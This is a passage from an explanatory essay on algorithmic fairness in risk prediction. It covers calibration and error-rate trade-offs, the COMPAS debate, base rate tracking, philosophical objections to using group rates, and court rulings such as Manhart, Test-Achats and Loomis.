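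The blind model's scores also correspond to different risks for men and women. A score of 30% means a 40% risk for a man and a 20% risk for a woman. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a judge who knows this has a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. Sex would then still affect the decision, but through the judge's rough adjustment rather than a measured rate.

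Calibration within groups can protect disadvantaged groups as well as advantaged ones. *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart, 2024) describes a hypothetical tool that gives some defendants a score of two thirds, though 80% of the white defendants with that score reoffend and only 40% of the Black defendants do. The tool is too lenient towards the white defendants and too harsh towards the Black defendants, and checking calibration within each group would reveal this.

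### Why calibrated scores produce unequal error rates

Calibration has a consequence that many people find unfair. Suppose a tool scores everyone's risk of reoffending as either 80% or 10%, and both scores are calibrated in two groups of 700 people. In one group 50% reoffend, and in the other 20% do. A court flags everyone who scores 80%.

| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 400 people, 320 reoffend | 100 people, 80 reoffend |
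| Score of 10% | 300 people, 30 reoffend | 600 people, 60 reoffend |
| All | 700 people, 350 reoffend | 700 people, 140 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 80 of 350, or 22.9% | 20 of 560, or 3.6% |
| False negative rate | 30 of 350, or 8.6% | 60 of 140, or 42.9% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would not reoffend that the court flags. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who would reoffend that it does not flag. The court is more than six times as likely to flag a person who would not reoffend if that person is in the higher-rate group, although it treats everyone with the same score alike. This is because far more people in that group have the high score, and one in five people with that score does not reoffend.

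Chouldechova gives an equation that connects these quantities for any tool that labels people as high or low risk:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the group's base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share p(1−FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1−p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the equation for FPR.

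In the example, PPV is 80% for both groups, so the middle factor is 1/4 for both. But p/(1−p) is 1 for the higher-rate group and 1/4 for the lower-rate group. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

This accounts for much of the dispute about COMPAS. Chouldechova analysed records that the news organisation ProPublica had published on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County. In those records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk. At that cut-off, PPV was about the same for both groups, but the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Some critics preferred a cut-off of 7, but the error rates still differed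 substantially there.

With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even if PPV and the false negative rate are the same for both groups. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders, which widened the gap. The unequal errors could therefore result from the difference in recorded rates without any other racial fault in the tool, though they don't rule one out.

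Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores rather than labels. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted property get the same average score in each group, and so do people who do not have it. The scores in the example above fail the last two conditions, since they average 74% and 50% in the two groups for people who reoffend, and 26% and 12.5% for people who do not. A predictor can meet all three conditions only if it is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, and it can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those two cases.

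The theorem holds regardless of how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's. It also applies to a tool that has no access to the group label.

A court could still require equal false positive rates. It could raise the lower-rate group's false positive rate to 22.9% by randomly flagging another 120 of the group's members who score 10%, but 108 of them would not reoffend. Lowering the higher-rate group's false positive rate to 3.6% would mean leaving about 340 of its 400 high scorers unflagged, and about 270 of those would reoffend. Defenders of calibration regard these as real harms done only to equalize a statistic. Collecting better evidence about each person is more promising, since it can reduce both false positives and false negatives.

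### Coins and rooms

None of this settles whether unequal error rates are unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend either standard, and some scholars concluded from the theorems that any prediction must be unfair in some way. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because fairness does not require a rule that a perfectly fair predictor can break.

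His example uses coins with different chances of landing heads. Someone hands the coins out at random and then sends each person at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of heads. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly the expected proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

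| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads | 50% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct when it predicts heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct when it predicts tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

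Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed, and this program meets only one, calibration within groups, even though the rooms have equal base rates. Yet the program doesn't use room membership, and it makes the best possible predictions from the only relevant information. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair, and so harder to predict.

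Hedden argues that even if people won or lost money on the predictions, the program would still not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. This is his reply to the objection that a prediction cannot be unfair until someone acts on it. He also extends the example to a calibrated tool that predicts loan defaults for borrowers randomly assigned to two rooms. The tool may violate the same ten criteria, but it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

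This is a good argument against treating any of the ten criteria as a universal requirement. Its support for calibration is less clear, since the example neither rules calibration out as a requirement of fairness nor proves that it is one. Hedden defends calibration on the familiar ground that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone who gets it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and doubts that algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others.

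The claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone also depends on which groups someone has checked. A score can be calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for men and women or for old and young people. The philosopher Lily Hu makes this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Stewart's version is a theorem that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible way of dividing a population.

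In the coin example, the labels make the rooms irrelevant, so the program has no need for a group base rate. In a footnote, Hedden considers coins without labels, where those in room A are known to have a 10% chance of heads and those in room B a 30% chance. If the rooms are equally full, a program that ignores them should give everybody 20%, which is twice the true chance in room A and two thirds of the true chance in room B. The program can be calibrated within groups only if it uses the room. Hedden suggests that this may be a real dilemma, but he would give up blindness rather than calibration if one had to go. This footnote is the paper's most direct support for keeping base rates, though it relies on a judgment that others may not share.

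### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. The developers of COMPAS could not release each defendant a thousand times, so they had to use the records of other defendants. This is like tossing a thousand different coins once each and assuming they are all the same.

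They think the difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. They compare two ways for a car insurer to set a driver's price. One uses only the driver's own history, and the other uses the accidents of other people of the same age and sex, which are not the driver's fault. In their view, the second method is wrong unless other considerations outweigh the wrong. They often do, as when an emergency doctor uses statistics about a patient's race to choose the treatment most likely to save the patient's life.

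If predictions from other people's data need a justification, it may come with conditions. One might be that the harm from mistakes must be proportionate across groups, and equal error rates could be a way to achieve that. Viganò and colleagues argue only that a fair prediction about coins gives no reason to discard any of the criteria for predictions about people, and they do not claim to know which criterion is right.

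The reply is right that the coins differ from COMPAS, but Hedden's version with borrowers randomly assigned to rooms already addresses part of this difference. A loan model learns from other people's data, and its error rates can still differ between the rooms without the model being unfair to the people in either one. If using other people's data is wrong, it is wrong in both rooms, and equal error rates would not obviously fix that.

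The insurance example also relies on data about other drivers. A driver who has had no accidents in three years has an observed accident rate of zero, but an insurer can't cover them for free. To set a price, the insurer needs to know how often other drivers with the same record go on to crash. The philosopher Frederick Schauer argues more generally that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that people can generalise from one person's past to that person's future. That works for a friend who is always late, but few of the outcomes that courts and banks want to predict happen to one person often enough to support such a generalisation.

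Their objection therefore applies to almost all statistical prediction, including prediction from criminal records and income, not just prediction from race or sex. Hedden accepts a more specific difference, which is that rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land.

### Base rate tracking

Eva agrees that scores should reflect real differences between groups, but in 2022 proposed a different test, *base rate tracking*. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. If 50% of one group and 20% of another reoffend, their average scores should be 30 percentage points apart.

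Tracking requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, so a tool can neither exaggerate a difference nor hide one. The ban on hiding differences supports keeping base rates, because a model that gave the same average score to two groups with different base rates would break the rule.

Eva introduced the rule because some unfair scores satisfy a weak form of calibration. *Weak calibration* requires only that people with the same score have the same risk in each group, even if the score doesn't match that risk. Suppose a city has two groups of borrowers, and in both groups 20% of those in the north default and 30% of those in the south do. A bank that gives everyone in the north a score of 10% and everyone in the south a score of 60% meets weak calibration, because people with the same score default at the same rate in both groups.

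But suppose four fifths of one group live in the north and four fifths of the other live in the south. The groups' default rates are 22% and 28%, but their average scores are 20% and 50%, so the bank has turned a 6-point difference into a 30-point one. This resembles *redlining*, in which lenders refuse people because of where they live and so exclude a racial minority without mentioning race. Eva argues that tracking is better than many other group criteria at detecting redlining.

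The bank's scores would also fail full calibration, which Hedden uses, as do Kleinberg and colleagues. Full calibration requires the scores to be 20% in the north and 30% in the south. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that any fully calibrated predictor tracks base rates. If each group's average score equals its base rate, the gap between the groups' average scores must equal the gap between their base rates.

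Tracking is a strictly weaker requirement than calibration, because scores can track base rates without being calibrated. Stewart and colleagues describe two groups with base rates of two thirds and one third, in which everyone in the first group scores five sixths and everyone in the second scores one half. The gap between the groups' scores matches the gap in their base rates, but both groups' scores are one sixth too high, so neither group is calibrated. Eva also acknowledges that a tool could swap the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant from the same group without changing the group's average, so he treats tracking as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

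Since tracking asks for less than calibration, one might hope that it would be compatible with equal error rates. Stewart and colleagues proved that it is not, and a short calculation shows why. Let μ be a group's base rate, f⁺ the average score of people without the predicted property, and f⁻ the average amount by which the scores of people with the property fall short of 1. The group's average score is then

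(1−μ) f⁺ + μ(1−f⁻) = f⁺ + μ(1 − f⁺ − f⁻)

If f⁺ and f⁻ are the same in groups A and B, the gap between their average scores is

(μ_A − μ_B)(1 − f⁺ − f⁻)

Tracking requires this to equal μ_A − μ_B. If the base rates differ, that is possible only when f⁺ and f⁻ are both zero, meaning the predictor makes no errors. Full calibration implies tracking, so the result also covers the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

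The formula also implies that equal error rates make a useful but imperfect predictor understate the difference between groups. In the court example, f⁺ and f⁻ are both 0.26 for the higher-rate group. If they were also 0.26 for the lower-rate group, the groups' average scores would be about 14 points apart, although their true rates are 30 points apart. Eva had suggested that tracking could compare ratios instead of differences, but Stewart and colleagues showed that this version also conflicts with equal error rates.

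Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose *spanning*, a much weaker requirement that is compatible with equal error rates. It requires each group's base rate to lie between that group's lowest and highest scores. In one of their examples, the error rates are equal, the base rates are one third and two thirds, and the average scores are four ninths and five ninths. The gap between the average scores is only a third of the gap between the base rates. Someone who insists on equal error rates can therefore keep some connection between scores and base rates, but not the one Eva wants.

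COMPAS does badly by Eva's standard, base rate tracking. In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo, Rando and colleagues measured in four ways how far its average scores for different ethnic groups depart from their actual rates of reoffending. They found significant departures with all four and concluded that people who accept base rate tracking have good reason to worry about racial bias in the tool. So COMPAS can pass weak calibration and still fail a test designed by someone who thinks base rates should count. The result needs some caution because a COMPAS score of 8 does not mean an 80% risk, so comparing average scores with rates of reoffending requires choosing a common scale. This is a good reason to use several measures.

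The rule rests on Eva's intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport security as a counterexample. Passengers do not all pose the same risk, but everyone's bags are scanned, and many people would think it unfair to check riskier passengers more. Eva could answer that the example is about the airport's actions, not its predictions, because the airport could estimate each passenger's risk accurately and still scan every bag.

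### Recorded rates and the purpose of a decision

Calibration and base rate tracking both compare scores with records, so they help only if the records are right. The COMPAS debate is about reoffending, but the data mostly record new arrests. If 60% of the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and the police arrest 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the recorded rates are 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. Nobody has shown that this happened there, but a calibration check on those records could not rule it out. Critics also object to using even correct rates, because injustice may have produced them.

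The case for keeping base rates also assumes that the decision should follow from the most accurate prediction. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) accepts that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group, but argues that this matters for what people should believe, while fairness is usually about what they should do. Hedden and Eva can accept much of this, since both distinguish whether a prediction is fair from whether its use is fair. Eva allows that a decision-maker might reasonably give a member of a disadvantaged group a better outcome than someone else with the same score.

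Chouldechova's analysis shows how much the effect of risk scores can depend on their use. If a court gave the maximum sentence to everyone with a high score and the minimum to everyone else, people who would not reoffend would get longer sentences on average in the group with the higher false positive rate. The gap would equal the difference between the groups' false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With the rates of 22.9% and 3.6% from the earlier example, and sentences of five years and one year, it would be about nine months. If probation officers used the same scores to decide who gets help finding work or housing, the same errors would give the higher-rate group more help.

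## The case against judging people by their group's rate

Critics give four separate reasons why a court could do wrong by using a group's rate of reoffending, even if it knew the rate exactly. A defendant may have a claim to be treated as an individual. The rate may result from injustice, in which case acting on it adds to the injustice. A belief about someone may require more evidence when a mistake would be morally worse. And decisions may create the rates that seem to justify them.

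### Treatment as an individual

Viganò and colleagues hold that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. If that meant using only facts about the person being judged, it would rule out nearly all prediction, since an insurer can learn little even from a driver's own record without data about other drivers.

In *We Are All Different* (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a more workable reading of the demand to treat people as individuals. On his account, it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. In the hospital from the surgery example, a program that uses only a woman's sex gives her a 10% chance of being a doctor. It fails the test because it ignores the fact that she operated. A program that uses the surgery but ignores her sex gives her 69%, and it also fails because her sex is relevant. A program that uses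 both facts gives her 50% and passes. On this reading, the demand for individual treatment is a reason to keep base rates.

Using all the available information about a person does not seem to answer the whole complaint. Suppose an employer reads everything in a woman's file and then marks her down because women of her age are more likely than men to leave within two years. She may still feel that the decision treated her as an example of her group rather than as an individual.

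Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, tries to explain this in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) by appealing to autonomy, meaning people's capacity to shape their own lives. He sets two conditions. The decision-maker must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how the person has used that capacity. And if the judgment concerns the person's choices, the decision-maker must not reach it in a way that disparages their ability to choose. An employer who ignored the woman's ten years in her last job would breach the first condition, and one who assumed that her sex had already settled what she would do would breach the second.

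Eidelson's account explains why some uses of group rates seem worse than others. Nobody chooses to have a high risk of breast cancer, so a doctor who uses a patient's sex to estimate that risk does not disrespect her autonomy. A parole board that uses sex to predict crime comes closer to doing so, because people choose whether to commit crimes. The account also applies to decisions that involve no protected group, such as a bank's refusal to consider anything about an applicant beyond their postcode.

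A model can still satisfy both conditions while using a group rate. Suppose 20% of one group of borrowers default and 10% of another, and that a long record of punctual payment is 50 times as common among people who go on to repay as among those who default. For borrowers with such a record, the risks fall to about 0.5% and 0.2%. The model has given their conduct as much weight as the evidence supports, and a risk of 0.5% hardly implies that a borrower cannot choose to repay. The claim to individual treatment is therefore a strong objection to using a group rate instead of a person's record, but a much weaker objection to using the two together.

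### Rates that injustice produced

In the 1990s, some American insurers refused to cover women whose partners had beaten them, or charged them more, on the grounds that these women were more likely to need medical care or to die. The insurers may have been right about the risk. Deborah Hellman uses this example in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). The women's partners had already wronged them and so raised their risk, and the insurers then used the higher risk as a reason to make the women worse off. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice* and argues that people have a duty to avoid it, although other considerations can outweigh the duty.

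Her argument applies even when the data are accurate, and it doesn't depend on group membership, since the insurers were using a fact about each woman's own history. It therefore covers cases that the claim to individual treatment leaves out. An insurer could study a woman's medical file carefully, give every detail its proper weight, and still compound the wrong her partner did to her.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman suggests looking for this problem by comparing the ratio of a model's false positive rate to its false negative rate across groups. If the ratios differ, the data may be biased or the model may be compounding an earlier injustice. In the last section's court example, the ratio was about 2.7 in the higher-rate group and 0.08 in the lower-rate group, even though the example involved no injustice. The difference in base rates was enough to produce the gap. Unequal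 ratios are therefore a reason to investigate a group's history, but we can't infer that history from the ratios alone.

Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) extends the worry to prediction in general, which it compares to a mirror. A forecast assumes that, without intervention, whatever happened more often to one group in the past will happen more often to it in future. If police arrested Black people more often than white people, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people. Replacing the model with a judge doesn't avoid this, because a judge also predicts from past experience, and Mayson calls the judge's forecast a cloudier reflection of the same past.

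She rejects three popular remedies for this reason:

- Removing race and the inputs that correlate with it either leaves the disparity in place or makes the tool less useful.
- Adjusting the scores until the groups match requires knowledge of the true offending rates, which people generally do not have. Without it, the adjusted scores describe neither the data nor any known reality.
- Abandoning algorithms hides the disparity, since nobody can inspect a judge's intuitions in the same way.

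Mayson's own proposal depends on whether the data are fair. If the risk that matters is serious crime and no data record it fairly, the state has no basis for predicting it and should not detain people on a prediction of something easier to measure, such as any arrest. If the data are fair, the state should keep the prediction but change its response, supporting people at high risk instead of restraining them wherever it can. This fits well with Hellman's duty not to compound injustice, because a probation office that uses a high score to find someone a flat treats the effects of past injustice as a reason to help.

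Zhang instead argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) that wherever courts use pretrial risk tools, the fairest version would lower the scores of Black defendants. She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea of *relational equality*, which requires that everyone have the basic capabilities they need to relate to others as equals. Black communities in the United States already have less secure access to those capabilities, so pretrial detention can harm them more than it harms white communities. Zhang does not defend the tools themselves, and allows that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still.

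Zhang's remedy could help defendants immediately, whereas Mayson's requires courts and legislatures to change how they respond to risk. But a lowered score no longer estimates risk, and a judge who knew about the adjustment could mentally reverse it. If an agency used the same scores to decide who gets housing or treatment, the adjustment would also give Black defendants lower priority. A court could get the effect Zhang wants without these problems by leaving the scores alone and setting a higher detention threshold for Black defendants, though judges might find an openly different threshold harder to accept.

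The best reply to Hellman is that the duty not to compound injustice covers too much. A medical school that rejects an applicant because her terrible secondary school never taught her chemistry also uses the effects of an injustice against its victim. Hellman can answer that the school's duty to future patients outweighs its duty to the applicant. But if nearly every selection compounds some injustice, we can only decide which selections are wrong by weighing this duty against others, and Hellman's principle gives little guidance on how to do that.

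Whether to end a surcharge on victims of abuse depends partly on the cost to other people. If 5% of an insurer's customers are victims with expected claims of $3,000 a year, and everyone else's expected claims are $1,000, a single premium of $1,100 covers them all, so ending the surcharge costs each of the others $100 a year. If half the customers had the higher risk, the single premium would be $2,000, and some of the people paying the extra $1,000 might be victims of other injustices.

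It can also be hard to tell whether a rate comes from injustice. Bambauer and Zarsky's *Fair-Enough AI* (2025) discusses a lender that used a model to price student loan refinancing and charged a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, more than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* listed this as algorithmic discrimination. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that the two universities differ greatly in their students' test scores and later incomes. They ask whether the accusation of discrimination would hold if graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white university with similar career prospects, paid the same as Howard's. They also ask how much it is fair to raise interest for all borrowers by making the model ignore the university.

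If the lender treated Idaho graduates the same way, that would show it was not singling out Black borrowers, but it would not answer Hellman, because the same interest rate could compound an injustice for a Howard graduate and not for an Idaho graduate. Applying her principle therefore requires knowing the history of each group's circumstances, which a lender is unlikely to know. The principle also fits group rates imperfectly, because a group that has suffered injustice includes some people who were barely affected by it. Eidelson (2021) separates two complaints. One is that a decision wrongs a particular person by building on a wrong done to them. The other is that many such decisions together sustain a damaging pattern of which groups get what. The second complaint doesn't require tracing a particular borrower's disadvantages to their source.

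### Whether moral stakes affect belief

The objections so far concern what people do with an accurate rate. Some philosophers think it can be wrong even to draw a conclusion about a person from such a rate.

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was one of few Black members. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black people a guest saw at the club were probably attendants, so a guest who noticed this would have learned something true. Tamar Gendler discusses the incident in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) and argues that people who reject racial inequality but live in a society shaped by race face a dilemma. They can avoid learning such frequencies and lose accuracy, or learn them and use mental effort to control the associations that come to mind automatically, often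 without complete success.

But accuracy and equality were not really in conflict at the club. Franklin recalled telling the woman that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. If 90% of the Black men in the building were attendants, and 1% of attendants were out of uniform, a Black man without a uniform would have had only about an 8% chance of being an attendant. Katherine Puddifoot (2017) replies to Gendler more generally that even a stereotype that matches the true rate can lead people to overlook or misread evidence about the individual, so relying on it may reduce accuracy.

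Cases with no uniform to notice are harder. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) imagines someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most of the Salvadorans at Jones's school are janitors. She explains what is wrong with this inference by appealing to *moral encroachment*, the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. This view grew out of the more general idea that practical stakes can affect justification. A cook who is 95% sure that a sauce contains no peanuts may reasonably take that for granted when serving most people, but not when serving someone with a severe allergy, because the evidence is the same but a mistake would do more harm.

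The same reasoning can apply to Jones. It makes sense to treat something as settled, rather than check, only if

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of checking

where p is the probability that it is true. If 90% of the school's Salvadoran employees are janitors and the insult of a mistake is 50 times as costly as asking Jones what he does, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. A visitor should ask. Bolinger adds that such mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. If visitors generally rely on the rate, a Salvadoran teacher will have to correct them all year, while other teachers never will. Each visitor sees one small error, but the teacher experiences all of them.

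Other versions of moral encroachment go further. Sarah Moss (2018) argues that when we form beliefs about a person, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that they may be an exception to the statistics. While that possibility remains open, we do not know that the generalisation holds for them. Moss also applies this to beliefs about probabilities, so even "Jones is probably a janitor" could fall short of knowledge. Rima Basu (2019) holds that a belief can itself wrong someone. In one of her examples, a waiter has good evidence that Black diners tip less than average and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu thinks the waiter has wronged the diner even if the diner does leave a small tip.

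The obvious objection is that morality cannot alter evidence. If nine in ten of the school's Salvadoran employees are janitors, that proportion is the same whether or not Jones is insulted. Georgi Gardiner (2018) argues that ordinary standards of evidence are enough to explain what is wrong with the objectionable beliefs. People who hold them have usually generalised too far or ignored contrary evidence, as the woman at the Cosmos Club did. When someone has made no such mistake, Gardiner thinks their belief has no defect as a belief, whatever we think of how they behave. Discouraging people from drawing uncomfortable conclusions is also dangerous, because an investigator who wants to find out whether the school keeps Salvadorans in low-paid jobs has to count how many of them are janitors.

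Bolinger can accept most of this. Her argument concerns what people take as settled, and reporting a probability of 90% does not treat anything as settled. Her version therefore supports a rule about when a program or its user may act on a number or state it as a fact, but gives no reason to remove the rate from the program. Moss's version would apply to the probability itself, so it is more exposed to Gardiner's objection.

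Moral encroachment is also less useful in some of the most serious cases. A court that detains everyone whose risk is above 25% does not need to believe that any particular person will reoffend, and it may expect most of them not to. Raising the standard for outright belief would therefore not prevent any of those detentions.

### Rates that decisions create

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury built a full model of Kenneth Arrow's point that employers' expectations can affect who acquires skills. In their model, two groups have the same abilities and training costs. Workers decide whether to train. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and decide whom to promote to a skilled job.

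A hypothetical example shows how the groups can come to differ. The skilled job is worth an extra $10,000 to a worker. In both groups, training costs $3,000 for 30% of people, $6,000 for 40% and $12,000 for the remaining 30%. Of the trained workers, 40% pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Of the untrained workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer loses twice as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so employers promote anyone whose chance of being trained is above two thirds.

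Everyone who passes must be trained and everyone who fails must be untrained. The group's rate therefore matters only for workers with unclear results.

| | Group expected to be 70% trained | Group expected to be 30% trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained | 87.5% | 56% |
| Employers promote workers with unclear results | Yes | No |
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 40% |
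| Chance of promotion if untrained | 20% | 0% |
| Expected gain from training | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share who find training worthwhile | 70% | 30% |

The last row matches the expectations at the top, so employers who expect 70% of one group and 30% of the other to be trained turn out to be right about both, even though the groups initially differed only in what employers believed about them. An auditor who checked those beliefs against the records would find no error.

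Coate and Loury express this as a condition that the trained share π of each group must meet:

π = G(ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)])

Here s is the test standard that employers set for a group when they believe a share π of its workers is trained. F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the shares of untrained and trained workers who score below that standard, ω is the extra pay, and G(c) is the share of people whose training costs no more than c. If more than one value of π satisfies the equation, two identical groups can end up with different shares of trained workers.

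Employers lose from this too. If the gain from promoting one trained worker is one unit, employers now make 12 units from every 100 workers in the lower group, and would make 58 if the group's trained share rose to 70%. But one small firm can't raise that share, because people decide whether to train according to their chances in the whole market. If it alone promoted the lower group's workers with unclear results, it would lose 10 units per 100 workers. So Phelps's point that competition rewards employers who use accurate rates still holds here, even though using those rates makes everyone poorer.

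If the employers stopped using the group label, the outcome would depend on the groups' sizes. If the lower group makes up a fifth of all workers, 62% of the workforce is trained, which is high enough for employers to promote everyone with an unclear result. The gain from training then rises to $8,000 in both groups, and the lower group's training rate catches up. But if the lower group makes up four fifths of workers, only 38% of the workforce is trained. Employers then promote nobody with an unclear result, and the higher group's training rate falls to 30% as well.

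Requiring employers to promote the same share of each group can also fail. If the lower group makes up a fifth of the workforce, employers promote 76% of the higher group. The cheapest way to match that is to promote some members of the lower group who failed the test. An untrained member of the lower group would then have a 66% chance of promotion, so training would add only 34 percentage points, worth about $3,400. Still only 30% of the lower group would train, and employers would keep thinking the group less qualified. Coate and Loury called this a *patronising* equilibrium. They found that, depending on the details, affirmative action can instead equalise the groups.

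There is some evidence of similar effects in real workplaces. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied new cashiers in a French grocery chain whose shifts put them under different managers more or less at random. Minority cashiers missed more work and scanned items more slowly when they worked under managers who scored as more biased on an association test. A model trained on those scanning speeds would learn a group difference that the managers had helped to cause. This effect came through daily contact with managers, not through decisions about training as in Coate and Loury's model.

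Detention may have a similar effect on crime. Zhang cites a 2013 study for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which found that low- and moderate-risk defendants detained for even a few days had higher rates of new criminal activity years later. A 2018 study found more rearrests among people detained for at least three days than among people released sooner, after adjusting for their initial risk. Zhang takes this to mean that detention makes people more likely to reoffend. That is plausible, since someone can lose their job after a few days in jail, but judges may also have detained people for reasons the data did not record.

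The effect on group rates could be modest. In the last section's example, the court wrongly flagged 80 of the 700 people in the higher-rate group and 20 of the 700 in the lower-rate group. If detention raised the wrongly flagged people's later risk by 20 percentage points, it would add 16 reoffenders to the first group and 4 to the second. The 30-point gap between the groups would grow by about 1.7 points, and a model trained on the new records would learn the wider gap.

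Not all rates respond to decisions in this way. For example, insurers' prices are not the reason women live longer than men. The objection therefore applies only where decision-makers influence the outcome they are predicting. In those cases, checking that a rate is accurate cannot justify using it.

### Courts on true generalisations

Judges have disagreed about whether organisations may act on accurate group rates. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department had required women to pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average and so collect more. The US Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but still found a breach of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It reasoned that many women would not live as long as the average man, and that the statute protects individuals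 from unequal treatment because of their sex. The Court answered the argument that men would now subsidise women by saying that insurance always works this way, with healthy people paying for the care of the sick.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states exempt insurers whose accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Court struck down the exemption with effect from December 2012. It reasoned more narrowly than the American court, holding that an exemption with no time limit contradicted the directive's stated aim of equal treatment. The decision also ended the lower car insurance premiums that young women had paid because they crash less often than young men.

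In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis, who objected that the tool took his sex into account. The court held that including sex made the score more accurate, and that this benefited defendants as well as the justice system. But it also held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings about the tool, including a warning that it is based on group data.

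The rulings differ partly because the legal claims did. Title VII explicitly bars unequal treatment by sex, whereas Loomis claimed a denial of due process, not of equal protection. But the rulings fit the philosophical arguments badly. Nobody at the pension fund could have known how long a particular woman would live, so the department could argue that it had met Lippert-Rasmussen's standard of using the information reasonably available, yet it lost. Eidelson's account would give more reason to object to predictions about crime, which people choose, than to predictions about lifespan, which they mostly don't choose, but the courts allowed the crime prediction and prohibited the lifespan one.

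*Manhart* also does not mean that American law bars every use of a protected trait. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that a tool may sometimes use race to decide which other facts to consider. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. If so, a tool could ignore unstable housing for Black defendants, which would make it more accurate and make its errors less unfair.

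### Disparate impact since April 2025

An employer can also disadvantage a group without using the group label. American law calls this *disparate impact*, and the Supreme Court first recognised it as a ground for liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, which shut out many Black workers. The Court noted that these workers had received an inferior education in segregated schools. *Griggs* therefore looks like a case of compounded injustice, and Hellman has proposed the duty to avoid compounding injustice as a moral basis for disparate impact law.

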